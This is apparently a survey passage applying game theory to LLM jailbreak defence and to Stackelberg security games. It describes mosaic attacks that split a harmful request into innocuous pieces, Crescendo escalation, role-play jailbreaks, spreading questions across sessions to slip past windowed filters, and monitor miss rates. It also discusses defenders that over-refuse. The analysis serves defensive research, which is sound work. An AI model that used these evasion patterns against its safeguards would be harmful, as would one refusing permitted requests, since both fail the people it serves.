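In a longer conversation, every history of messages starts a subgame. Han and Zhu define its value by backward induction, which finds the best final move for every possible history, then the best move before that given what will follow, and so on back to the start. In their example, a user asks the model to play a dangerous character. The model declines the role and offers a harmless safety tip. The user then asks how the character would explain the subject of the tip, and the model complies. If training scored one turn at a time, the model's first reply would look as safe as a flat refusal. Backward induction gives that reply a lower value because of the follow-up it makes possible.

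Han and Zhu's payoffs count only jailbreaks, so refusing at every point is an equilibrium here too, and even a subgame-perfect one.

The full tree of conversations is too large to search, so the goal is a *local ε-equilibrium*, in which the current prompt fails and the nearby prompts sampled by the search succeed at an average rate of at most ε. This average is a weak standard against an attacker who keeps trying. If ε is 0.01, an attacker who draws a hundred of these prompts at random can have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works.

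### Hidden intent and the mosaic game

Both players in Han and Zhu's game see everything that matters, but a real defender sees the messages without knowing the purpose behind them. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues model this as a game of *N* turns in which only the user knows their own type, malicious or benign. The game has one test for whether a single exchange is harmful on its own and another for whether the whole conversation is. A *mosaic* is a conversation that fails the second test although every exchange in it passes the first. For example, questions about a building's opening hours, staff rota and alarm supplier are each ordinary, but the answers could together help a burglar. The defender loses 1 if a malicious user completes a harmful conversation and gets 0 otherwise. Helpfulness to benign users is scored separately, from 0 to 1.

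A defender that sees only the current prompt cannot be both safe and useful (Theorem 4.1). It must give a real answer with the same probability *p* whether the prompt is a fair question or the last piece of a mosaic. The malicious user then succeeds with probability at least *p*, so perfect safety requires *p* = 0, which means refusing the fair question too.

A defender that remembers only the last few prompts has the same problem. For any window shorter than the conversation, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues construct two conversations that differ only in their first prompt. By the final turn that prompt has left the window, so the two conversations look the same to the defender and the argument about *p* applies again. The window in this result contains only the user's prompts, because a defender that could reread its own replies might use them to store information about earlier prompts.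 Current chatbots usually have access to the whole conversation, so the result applies more to filters that check only recent messages, and to attackers who spread their questions over separate sessions or accounts.

Their solution is a *watchman*, a running state that the system updates after each exchange and passes to the defender. A history is unsafe to answer if a real answer now could lead to a harmful conversation for some malicious type, even if the defender refused everything afterwards. The watchman must never give the same state to a safe history and an unsafe one. The defender refuses in unsafe states and answers in safe ones. Theorem 5.1 shows that no conversation with this defender can be harmful, because the defender gives its last real answer in a safe state and only refuses after that.

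To show that this defender is also helpful, the theorem relies on the strong assumption that every answer a benign user needs is safe to give. Remembering earlier turns can help the defender tell an attacker from a benign user if their earlier questions differ. If both have asked exactly the same questions, the defender can't tell them apart and must refuse both or accept some risk.

### The cost of remembering

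An exact monitor for a mosaic attack of *m* pieces can need 2*ᵐ* states, one for each set of pieces that may have appeared. Twenty pieces give about a million states, but the monitor can record the current state with twenty yes-or-no entries, one for each piece.

Recognizing a completed mosaic may be harder. Suppose the system has stored *N* items and can only query a black box to learn whether a subset of them, together with the new prompt, is harmful. A deterministic method may have to query all 2*ᴺ* subsets, and randomized methods that may err up to a third of the time still need at least a third as many queries on average. This bound assumes that the harmfulness of one subset reveals nothing about another's. If adding information never makes a harmful set harmless, one query about the full set is enough. This condition is plausible in many real cases, so the bound is probably too pessimistic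 in practice.

Monitor errors are a more practical concern. If a monitor misses each unsafe history with probability at most δ, a conversation of *N* turns fails with probability at most *N*δ, which is 20% for δ = 1% and 20 turns. The bound δ has to hold even for the history the monitor is most likely to miss, because an attacker can search for it. A deterministic monitor that misses a single unsafe history has δ = 1, even if it is right on 99.9% of a test set.

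### Self-play with mosaic attacks

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues also trained attackers and defenders on three-turn conversations, with a separate adapter for each role. The defender saw the conversation so far, so these experiments test whether it can recognize a mosaic, rather than testing the theorems about limited memory. The table gives results, in percent, on 100 harmful and 100 benign requests held out of training.

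| Model | Attack success: both untrained | Trained attacker only | Trained defender only | Benign requests refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 17.0 | 29.0 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.0 | 74.3 | 48.5 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.5 | 17.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

Both roles improved on all three models, though the Gemma defender still failed almost half the time. Qwen and Gemma each judged their own conversations, which makes the absolute rates less reliable. The paper also reports gains on AdvBench, but 475 of that benchmark's 520 requests were in the training pool.

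After training, the Qwen defender refused more often from the first turn, while the Gemma defender improved mostly on the third. On harmful requests from WildJailbreak, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 27% to 42% on the first turn, from 43% to 62% on the second and from 54% to 74% on the third. Gemma's went from 3% to 2%, from 4% to 8% and from 7% to 22%. Gemma's pattern is closer to the theory's recommendation, which is to answer harmless pieces and refuse the one that completes the mosaic.

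Gemma's defence also transferred better than Qwen's to Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually instead of splitting a request into harmless parts. Crescendo's success rate fell from 73% to 61% against Gemma, but only from 28% to 27% against Qwen.

### Equilibrium when intent is hidden

Subgame perfection rules out few Nash equilibria in the mosaic game. A subgame has to start where the player about to move knows everything that has happened, and a defender that does not know the user's type never reaches such a point. If the user's type stays hidden throughout, the only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect. Subgame perfection then no longer excludes the defender that answers an unsent prompt unsafely one time in ten.

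Game theorists deal with this by adding beliefs. The simplest case is a signalling game, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes step by step. Chance draws the sender's type, the sender sees it and chooses a message, and the receiver sees only the message and chooses an action. In a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, the receiver holds a belief about the sender's type after every message and acts optimally given that belief. Wherever possible, the belief must follow from the players' strategies by Bayes' rule. If a share *m* of users is malicious, and malicious and honest users send prompt *x* with probabilities *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*), the defender should believe that the sender is malicious with probability

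*q*(*x*) = *m* *a*(*x*) / [*m* *a*(*x*) + (1 − *m*) *b*(*x*)].

Suppose 1% of users are malicious, honest users use a certain wording 1% of the time, and the model should refuse once *q* exceeds 10%. Malicious users can then use this wording up to 11% of the time before refusal becomes the better reply.

MAGIC's training also hides intent from the defender, because the reward for refusing depends on a seed that the defender never sees. MAGIC's theorem leaves this out. If a share *q* of the seeds behind a prompt is harmful, refusing earns 0.5 + *q* on average and an answer that the judge considers harmless earns 1.5 − *q*, so the defender should refuse when *q* is above one half. Half of the training seeds are harmful, but probably far fewer real requests are. A prompt that harmful and harmless seeds are equally likely to produce has *q* = 50% in training, but only 1% when 1% of users are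 malicious. A defender that has learned the training proportions will refuse too often.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the defender should believe about the sender of a prompt that nobody sends at equilibrium, because the formula becomes 0/0. The defender may believe anything, including that the sender must be malicious. If it believes that, it refuses, users avoid the wording, and no evidence corrects the belief. *Sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed in 1982, requires beliefs to be the limit of those that would arise if every player made every possible move with some small probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero. This makes beliefs at different points of a long conversation consistent with one another. With a single message, it rules out no belief about the sender of an unsent prompt, since suitable small probabilities can justify any of them.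 *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) uses a weaker definition that applies only to histories that occur with positive probability. For a defended model, that would give up the guarantee on unsent prompts, which was the reason for using a stronger concept than Nash equilibrium.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues avoid beliefs by requiring safety against every malicious type, however rare, so the developer does not have to estimate the share of malicious users. But to meet this standard, the defender must refuse any question that could complete some malicious user's mosaic, even if only one in a million people who ask it intends to do that.

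## Stackelberg equilibrium and the value of committing first

At a Nash equilibrium, each player plays a best response to the other's strategy, which it has to predict. An outside attacker has less to predict once a model is released, because the attacker can send it prompts and read its answers. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this order of play in 1934, using two firms, one of which sets its output before the other. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and plays a best response. If the strategy is mixed, the follower learns the probabilities of the leader's actions but not which action the leader will draw.

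### A commitment that beats the Nash equilibrium

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives a small game in which the leader benefits from committing first. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays *c* | Follower plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should play *a*, because its payoff is 1 higher than with *b* whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays *c*, so the only Nash equilibrium is (*a*, *c*), where the leader gets 1.

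If the leader commits to *b* instead, the follower plays *d* and the leader gets 2. A mixed commitment is better still. When the leader plays *b* with probability *q*, the follower gets 1 − *q* from *c* and *q* from *d*. These are equal at *q* = 1/2, and if the follower then plays *d*, the leader gets an average of 3 and 2, or 2.5. Playing *b* never benefits the leader directly, but committing to play it with some probability changes what the follower does. This works only if the leader can't back out. If it could switch to *a* after the follower had settled on *d*, the follower would expect this and play *c*, and the leader would get 1 again.

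The leader's payoff of 2.5 also depends on how the follower breaks a tie, since at *q* = 1/2 the follower could also play *c* and leave the leader with 0.5. The follower breaks ties in the leader's favour in a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* and against the leader in a *weak Stackelberg equilibrium*. To avoid the bad tie-break, the leader can set *q* slightly above 1/2, so that the follower strictly prefers *d*, and get 3 − *q*, just under 2.5. But no such *q* is optimal, because a value closer to 1/2 always gives more. A weak equilibrium may therefore not exist, which is one reason most work on security uses the strong version.

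### When commitment helps and when it makes no difference

If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy never does worse than at a Nash equilibrium. The leader can always commit to its Nash strategy, to which the follower's Nash reply is a best response. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) studies this advantage for all finite games, including those where ties complicate the analysis, and extends the comparison to correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player.

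A leader whose commitments are restricted can do worse by committing first than by moving simultaneously. In the example with two checks, a defender that has to announce one fixed check loses 2, compared with 4/3 in the Nash equilibrium. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies a leader that can commit only to certain sets of actions. If these sets divide the leader's range of actions into successive intervals, its payoff lies between what it would get with full commitment and with simultaneous moves. With other collections of sets, the leader can get less than its worst simultaneous-move payoff. A developer's commitment is probably partial too, since the released weights are fixed but the company can change the filters around them at any time.

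In a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies, full commitment neither helps nor hurts:

1. Suppose the defender commits to *d*. The attacker's payoff is −*V*, so every best response leaves the defender with the same amount, the minimum over *a* of *V*(*a*, *d*). Ties are harmless, and the strong and weak versions agree.
2. The defender therefore picks the *d* that achieves max over *d* of min over *a* of *V*(*a*, *d*).
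3. By the minimax theorem this equals the value *v*, which is also the defender's payoff at every Nash equilibrium.

If the attacker leads instead, the result is min over *a* of max over *d* of *V*(*a*, *d*), which is again *v*. For a zero-sum reward like the central one in Self-RedTeam, the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria therefore have the same value, as long as both players can use every mixed strategy. The values can differ when the payoffs are general-sum or the players cannot mix freely.

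### Security games

In a *security game*, a defender spreads limited resources over a set of targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. Covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker if that target is attacked, but the game need not be zero-sum. Airport police in Los Angeles and the US air marshals have used scheduling software built on these Stackelberg models. A defender may not know whether the attacker has watched its patrols, and therefore whether it is really a leader.

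A defender often doesn't need to know whether the attacker will observe its strategy before choosing a target. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy if any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. In security games, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best available payoff. Suppose a commitment left the attacker more than this minimum. Under the condition on coverage, the defender could rearrange its resources to protect each of the attacker's favourite targets more while keeping them the attacker's favourites. The defender would gain whichever one the attacker chose, so the original commitment was not optimal.

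Police dogs that guard one terminal at a time satisfy the condition, but air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours. In the following example, one resource can cover either both targets 1 and 2 or both targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
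| 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender much prefers an attack on target 1. If it covers the first pair with probability *c*, the attacker gets 5 − 3*c* from target 1 and 4 − *c* from target 2, which are equal at *c* = 1/2. A defender that commits to *c* = 1/2 draws the attack to target 1 and gets 9.5. With simultaneous moves, the defender has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, which the attacker never wants to attack, so it always covers the first pair. The attacker then picks target 2, and the defender gets −2.

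The equivalence can also fail when the attacker can strike several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with three targets, a defender that can cover one and an attacker that hits two. The attacker always hits the first target, and the defender loses 2 if that target is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. An attack on the second target causes a loss of 10 if it is uncovered and 9 if it is covered. For the third, the losses are 1 and 0. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender covers the first target, because coverage reduces the loss by 2 there and by only 1 elsewhere. The attacker then hits the first and second targets, for a loss of 10. A defender that can commit divides its coverage equally between the first and second targets. This is just enough to move the other attack from the second target to the third, and the expected loss falls to 2.

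In the experiments by Korzhyk and colleagues, Stackelberg and Nash equilibria hardly ever differed when the attacker could attack only one target, even if the defender had to cover targets in fixed groups. They differed in a relatively large share of games when the attacker could attack several. Outside attackers can probe a language model for many kinds of misuse at once, so the second result is probably more relevant. It suggests that a developer should sometimes protect heavily against the worst kind of misuse to push attackers towards something milder, even if that protection saves little once an attack is under way.

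The two concepts also require different knowledge. To find a Nash equilibrium, the attacker has to know the defender's payoffs. As a Stackelberg follower, the attacker only has to observe the defender's strategy, but the defender, as leader, has to know the attacker's payoffs.

### The fragility of mixed commitments

The defender's payoff of 9.5 in the four-target example depends on the attacker breaking a tie in the defender's favour. At *c* = 1/2 the attacker is indifferent, and if it chose target 2, the defender would get −2.5. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium *unstable* if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that if the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 there is a single optimal commitment, and it is either pure, or mixed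 and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure optimal commitment is also stable.

The example shows why this is typical. The defender wants as much coverage on target 1 as possible without making the attacker switch to target 2, so it raises *c* until the attacker is about to switch. The loss from a bad tie-break is also rarely negligible. When the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −*W* and *W*, the probability that the optimum is mixed and the loss is at most Δ is at most proportional to Δ/*W*, for large *W*.

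The defender can protect itself by stopping short of the switching point. If it lowers *c* to 0.4, the attacker gets 3.8 from target 1 and 3.6 from target 2, and the defender gets 9.4. This avoids the exact tie and lowers the defender's payoff by 0.1. But an attacker that misjudges its payoffs by more than 0.2 may still choose target 2, which would leave the defender with −2.6. Bulinski and colleagues therefore recommend methods that let the follower choose any response within some margin of its best, though they note that these methods do not scale to large games.

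Zero-sum games are an exception because all of the follower's best responses give the leader the same payoff. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since random payoffs have zero probability of being exactly zero-sum. The defender that runs one of its two checks with probability 2/3 has a stable mixed commitment because its game is zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues use general-sum rewards, which don't guarantee this stability.

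### Who leads in co-training

Releasing a model commits the developer to a strategy, at least until the next update. Training usually involves no such commitment, so neither model is a leader unless the training algorithm makes it one. The attacker moves first in the formal model of Wen and colleagues, but their training loop improves the attacker and the defender each as though the other's current weights were fixed, even though those weights then change.

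Some alignment methods do impose an order of play. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), the leader chooses which instructions a pool of models will compete on, anticipating which responses will be most informative for training. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains a follower to find responses on which a group of preference models disagree, while the leader learns to resist. A follower trained against this adaptive leader later satisfied 46.0% of the instructions in a standard test, compared with 38.5% for one trained against a fixed leader. Like the red-teaming experiments, this result supports training against an opponent that adapts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving first.

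For a model that will be released, it is natural to make the defender the leader in training too. The developer then has to predict how attackers will respond to each version of the model. Paulus and colleagues suggest keeping the trained attacker, under controlled access, as a reusable tool for stress-testing models. It could also stand in for the follower.

### Order of moves between neural networks

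The proof that order doesn't matter in zero-sum games assumes that players can use every mixed strategy. A neural network can only use the strategies that its weights can express, and generally no single network of the same size can reproduce a half-and-half mixture of two networks' behaviour. When players can't mix freely, max-min and min-max can differ even in a zero-sum game. For example, the defender with two checks loses 2 if it has to commit to one check first, but loses nothing if it can choose after seeing the attack.

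Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give a continuous example. One player chooses *x* to minimize sin(*x* + *y*) and the other chooses *y* to maximize it. The player who moves second can always get its best possible value, so the result is 1 if *x* is chosen first and −1 if *y* is chosen first. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, even if each player considers only small changes.

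If *x* leads, it must minimize the maximum of *f*(*x*, *y*) over *y*. A solution exists whenever *f* is continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded, but finding one is NP-hard in general, so no known method is efficient in every case. Jin and colleagues therefore define a *local minimax point*, where the follower cannot gain by a small change, and the leader cannot gain by one once the follower has made a small adjustment in response.

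The function *f*(*x*, *y*) = −*x*² + 5*xy* − *y*² has a local minimax point at (0, 0) that is not a Nash equilibrium. If *y* stayed at 0, the leader could lower *f* by moving *x* in either direction. But the follower would respond with *y* = 2.5*x*, which makes *f* equal to 5.25*x*², so a leader that expects this response keeps *x* at 0.

Ordinary gradient training misses the follower's response. At *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the slope of *f* in *x* is −2*x* + 5*y* = −2, so the minimizing player increases *x* and moves away from the solution. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, add a term for the follower's best response *r*(*x*):

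leader's slope = ∂*f*/∂*x* + (∂*f*/∂*y*) × *r*′(*x*).

Here *r*′ is 2.5, so the slope becomes −2*x* + 5*y* + 2.5(5*x* − 2*y*) = 10.5*x*. At *x* = 1 the slope is positive, so the leader moves back towards 0.

In zero-sum games, this procedure can stably converge only to local Stackelberg equilibria. Fiez and colleagues also give a version in which the follower takes ordinary gradient steps but learns faster than the leader. They tested their method on generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce artificial data and another to distinguish it from real data. The method removed the cycling that often disrupts this training. They also found that ordinary simultaneous training sometimes converges to Stackelberg equilibria that are not Nash equilibria.

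The exact correction needs second derivatives of the follower's objective, which would take a great deal of computation for a model with billions of weights. Jin and colleagues show that having the follower learn faster than the leader can be enough. As the follower's steps become much larger than the leader's, the stable resting points of ordinary gradient training become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. This describes where training can settle, but does not guarantee that it will settle or find the best solution overall. Some games have no local minimax point, and the leader's best solution need not be one.

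For co-training, this suggests updating the attacker many more times than the defender, so that the defender trains against something close to a best response. MAGIC gives each model 15 steps per turn, so neither is the fast follower.

A developer could also restore free mixing by training several defenders and drawing one at random for each conversation. With mixtures over weights, the minimax theorem holds again for continuous payoffs on closed and bounded sets, and the order of moves stops mattering. Jin and colleagues give a number of networks that is enough for a given accuracy, but it grows in proportion to the opponent's parameter count. For an attacker with billions of parameters, that number is too large to be practical, although far fewer defenders might be enough.

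### A defender that leads every turn

Han and Zhu call the solution of their game a *subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium*. Their defender leads in every round of a conversation and picks the best reply from that point on. The game is zero-sum and both players see everything, so backward induction gives the same value whichever player is called the leader. The defender therefore gains nothing from commitment beyond what ordinary subgame perfection would give it.

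Choosing the best reply at every turn is also weaker than committing to a policy for the whole conversation. Suppose a model permanently ends the conversation after one clear attempt at misuse. If the user's next question is harmless, answering it would be better for everyone, so a defender that optimizes at every turn would answer. A released model can end the conversation anyway, and some users who know this may not make the first attempt. This is the same kind of commitment as playing *b* in the two-by-two game, and subgame perfection rules it out. The issue doesn't come up with Han and Zhu's payoffs, because their defender loses nothing by refusing a harmless question.

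More practically, Han and Zhu give the leader a way to estimate the follower's response. Their "Purple Agent" starts from the current conversation and grows a tree of prompts that an attacker might try. It samples a candidate prompt, such as a role-play, finds the closest prompt already in the tree, writes a new one between the two in meaning, and tests it on the model. Harmless answers and redirections let the branch grow, refusals end it, and jailbreaks mark a region for the defence to block. The tree also supplies the nearby prompts for their local ε-equilibrium. Han and Zhu use the term "fragile safety" for cases where a prompt fails but many similar ones succeed. Any such search can miss attacks, so it tends to underestimate what a follower could achieve.

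### Deterring attackers through discovery and repair

A developer can also commit to security spending rather than to particular answers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a race to find one vulnerability, and also proves when repeated repair eventually covers a set of attacks. In the race, the defender first sets a discovery rate *m*, through automated tests and human red-teaming, and a repair rate μ, through incident response. The attacker observes both rates, chooses a search effort *a* at a cost of *c* per unit, and finds the vulnerability at rate *ra*.

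If the defender finds the vulnerability first, the race is over. The attacker wins with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*), and then has on average 1/μ units of time to use the exploit, each worth *v*. Its expected payoff is

(*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*.

The attacker raises its effort until the last unit brings in no more than it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*vrm* / [μ(*ra* + *m*)²] = *c*, so *ra* + *m* = √(θ*m*/μ), where θ = *vr*/*c*.

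The probability of compromise is therefore 1 − √(*m*μ/θ), as long as *m*μ is below θ. Once the discovery rate times the repair rate reaches θ, the attacker's optimal effort is zero, so the defender has deterred the attack. The table shows examples for θ = 4.

| Discovery rate *m* | Repair rate μ | Attacker's search rate *ra* | Probability of compromise | Expected time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
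| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The first two rows show that better discovery can make the attacker search faster to keep up, even though the probability of compromise still falls. Doubling either the discovery rate or the repair rate from 1 lowers that probability equally, but faster repair also shortens any compromise that occurs.

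Deterrence may still cost more than it is worth. Suppose both rates start at 1, the repair rate is fixed, and a compromise costs the defender 8 per unit of time. By Majumdar and Chavan's formula, the defender should raise *m* to 4, the level needed for full deterrence, only if each unit of discovery costs at most 1. If a unit costs 1.5, the defender should raise *m* to about 1.8, which leaves a one-in-three chance of compromise. If a unit costs 2 or more, it should leave *m* unchanged and accept the 50% risk.

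This game is general-sum, and commitment matters in it. If a deterred attacker is not searching, the defender loses nothing by cutting its discovery budget back to the starting level. With simultaneous moves, the defender would make that cut and the attacker would start searching again, so deterrence that requires extra spending is never a Nash equilibrium. Deterrence of this kind works only if attackers can see the investment and the defender can't quietly withdraw it. The attacker has a single best response to every pair of rates, so the commitment doesn't depend on how the attacker breaks ties, as most mixed commitments do.

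The threshold also depends on the attacker's costs. If automated tools cut the cost of a unit of search effort to a tenth, θ would rise tenfold, and the defender would have to make both discovery and repair about 3.2 times faster to keep the attacker out.

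## How Stackelberg security games were deployed and tested

In August 2007, the police at Los Angeles airport began using a Stackelberg model to decide where to put their checkpoints. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, believe this was the first time game theory had guided security operations. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built the software and later built similar systems for air marshals, airport screening, ports, trains and wildlife parks. In each system the defender is the leader, as a developer is when it releases a model. Most of the evidence about these systems comes from papers by their builders.

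### ARMOR from start to finish

Airport police cannot guard every road and terminal at once. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before 2007, police at Los Angeles airport staffed one vehicle checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and moved it between roads in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who wrote down the sequence could have predicted the next checkpoint. The police asked for a way to randomize, which people do badly by hand. The result was ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), which schedules checkpoints on the roads into the airport and bomb-sniffing dogs in its eight terminals.

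Pita, Jain and colleagues describe the process in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. The software first lists each side's options for a time slot. An attacker can use any inbound road or stay away, and the police can choose any set of roads they have enough officers to cover. The largest game, for several dog teams, had 784 options for the police and eight for the attacker.

Police experts then supply the payoffs. For a road, these depend on the damage an attacker could do by entering there, the attacker's capability, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, which falls as traffic gets heavier. ARMOR stores formulas that convert conditions such as passenger numbers into payoffs, so officers don't have to enter payoffs every day. The attacker's payoffs are estimates based on intelligence. The game is not zero-sum, since even a captured attacker may value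 the publicity.

Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, give sample payoffs for one target. If the police are covering the target when an attack comes, they get 5 and the attacker gets −10. If they are not, they get −20 and the attacker gets 30. When the police cover the target with probability *c*, the attacker expects

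−10*c* + 30(1 − *c*) = 30 − 40*c*.

This is positive until *c* reaches 75%. Above that level, an attacker who gets 0 for staying away would rather stay away. The police rarely have enough officers to reach that level everywhere, so the software looks for the coverage that leaves them best off after the attacker picks the most attractive target.

The police also don't know who the attacker is. ARMOR therefore uses a *Bayesian* Stackelberg game, in which the attacker belongs to one of several types, each with its own payoffs and probability. For example, there might be a 20% chance of a well-financed terrorist group and an 80% chance of an amateur. Every type observes the same police strategy and picks its best target. The police choose the strategy that maximizes their average payoff over the types.

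The airport police wanted the game to include at least four attacker types, which made it hard to solve. A standard method replaces the types with a single attacker whose plan specifies a target for each type. With eight terminals and four types, this attacker has 8⁴ = 4,096 plans. ARMOR's solver, DOBSS, finds the same solution by computing each type's reply separately. It solved a four-type game for the dog patrols within 80 seconds, while an earlier method could not solve a three-type game in 20 minutes.

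The solution is a set of probabilities, and ARMOR uses them to draw a schedule at random. Suppose the police can put checkpoints on two of three roads, A, B and C, and C matters least. The solver might give the pair A and B a probability of 70%, and each of the other two pairs 15%. ARMOR then draws one pair and shows it to the officers.

Officers can force a checkpoint, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. They might do this because of specific intelligence or because the state governor is flying, an example given by Tambe, Jain and colleagues in *Game Theory for Security*. If they forbid road C, all the probability moves to A and B, and the schedule stops being random. ARMOR therefore displays a warning when an officer forces a very unlikely combination or forbids a very likely one. Officers rarely used these controls, but Pita, Bellamane and colleagues think in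 *Security Applications* that the police would not have accepted the system without them. The officers objected to an early version that planned the dog patrols in minute detail, and preferred one that left them room to respond to events.

### What the later systems added

The US Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS on a limited scale in October 2009. IRIS had to handle far more targets. Specifying four payoffs for each of the 2,571 flights in one test week would have required 10,284 entries. IRIS instead calculates payoffs from attributes of the flights, which required 114 entries regardless of the number of flights.

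Air marshals also have to fly tours that bring them home, and the number of possible rosters can run into billions. IRIS starts with a few rosters and solves the game limited to those. It then searches for the roster that would improve the result most, adds it, and repeats until no addition helps. The final strategy is optimal for the full game because IRIS can search all legal rosters exactly at each step. Co-training has no such guarantee, because the attacker it trains may not find the best attack.

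The US Transportation Security Administration needed a system for more than 400 airports, with hundreds of security activities and threats as different as suitcase bombs and gunmen. Listing every threat at every airport was impractical, so in *GUARDS*, Pita, Tambe and colleagues generated the threats from the list of defences. For each area of an airport, their software creates threats that circumvent different combinations of security activities, and it reduces the attacker's payoff for each activity circumvented. In their example, a successful attack is worth 5 to the attacker, or 3 if the attacker has planned around one check. If an area has two similar checks and the agency runs one at random, an attacker who plans around one check succeeds half the time.

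GUARDS comes closest of these systems to handling an open-ended attack space. It needs a full list of defences but no list of attacks, and it assumes that a check will stop any attack not planned around it. Filters for language models are less reliable than that, because a new wording can get past an active filter.

PROTECT has scheduled Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) describes how the system lets patrols vary in thoroughness. In its example, a brief activity stops an attack half the time, and the Coast Guard gets 150 if the attack fails and −50 if it succeeds, so its expected payoff is 50. Contracted risk analysts valued the port's targets. The first version treated the game as zero-sum, so the team did not have to estimate the attacker's payoffs separately. PROTECT was the first of these systems to allow for attackers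 who make mistakes.

TRUSTS schedules fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro. The Metro had about 300,000 riders a day and no ticket barriers, and it lost an estimated $5.6 million a year to fare evasion. In the game, the attackers are passengers deciding whether to buy a ticket, and the defender is the sheriff's department, which maximizes its revenue from tickets and fines. The first schedules failed in practice because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. *Game Theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling* reports that even small rates of disruption can greatly affect such schedules. The builders switched to a policy that specifies how officers should continue after an interruption.

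PAWS plans patrols against poachers. At one point, Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda had 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres. Rangers there remove more than a thousand snares a year and record where they find them, so PAWS can use these records, rather than experts' estimates, to learn where poachers are likely to strike. It divides a park into squares one kilometre wide, predicts the risk in each, and plans routes that start and end at a ranger post.

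### Simulations and laboratory games

In the builders' simulations, game-theoretic schedules outperformed simpler methods by wide margins. Jain and colleagues used the actual payoffs from four of the airport's dog-patrol games. Six dog teams placed uniformly at random gave the police an average payoff of −1.47, while three teams with a game-theoretic schedule gave 1.11 and six gave 4.41. On a week of real flights with invented payoffs, uniform randomization did 19% worse than the method proposed for the air marshals. The 2011 paper's evidence for GUARDS comes entirely from simulations. On 20 random games with ten resources, GUARDS improved the defender's payoff by over 200% compared with two simpler methods.

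All of these comparisons assume that the payoffs are right and that the attacker makes the best response to the defender's strategy. The game-theoretic schedule is optimal by construction under those assumptions, so the simulations can show how large its advantage is within the model, but not whether the model is accurate.

A comparison with the airport's old schedules is more informative because the simulated attackers had to learn from what they saw. They watched a single checkpoint move among five roads for up to 100 days and used simple pattern recognition to predict its next position. The police did better with the game-theoretic schedule than with either a repeating cycle or a random schedule that never used the same road two days running. The researchers had found that the airport's real schedules also avoided using the same road on consecutive days.

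Taylor and colleagues tested some of the model's assumptions. Multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four did not change the best strategy for one or three checkpoints and changed it slightly for two, but they warn that other changes to the payoffs can alter a schedule completely. They also looked at ties between targets, which Bulinski and colleagues showed to be the weak point of most mixed commitments. In the dog-patrol games, however, the police did almost as well when the attacker broke ties at random or against them as when it broke ties in their favour, probably because the games were nearly zero-sum.

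The group also ran laboratory experiments in which paid volunteers played a game where they tried to steal treasure from pirates. The volunteers knew the payoffs, and the information they had about the pirates' defences ranged from nothing to the exact probabilities. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform randomization in every condition. These results don't depend on attackers choosing perfectly, although volunteers represent terrorists poorly.

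### Evidence that schedules became less predictable

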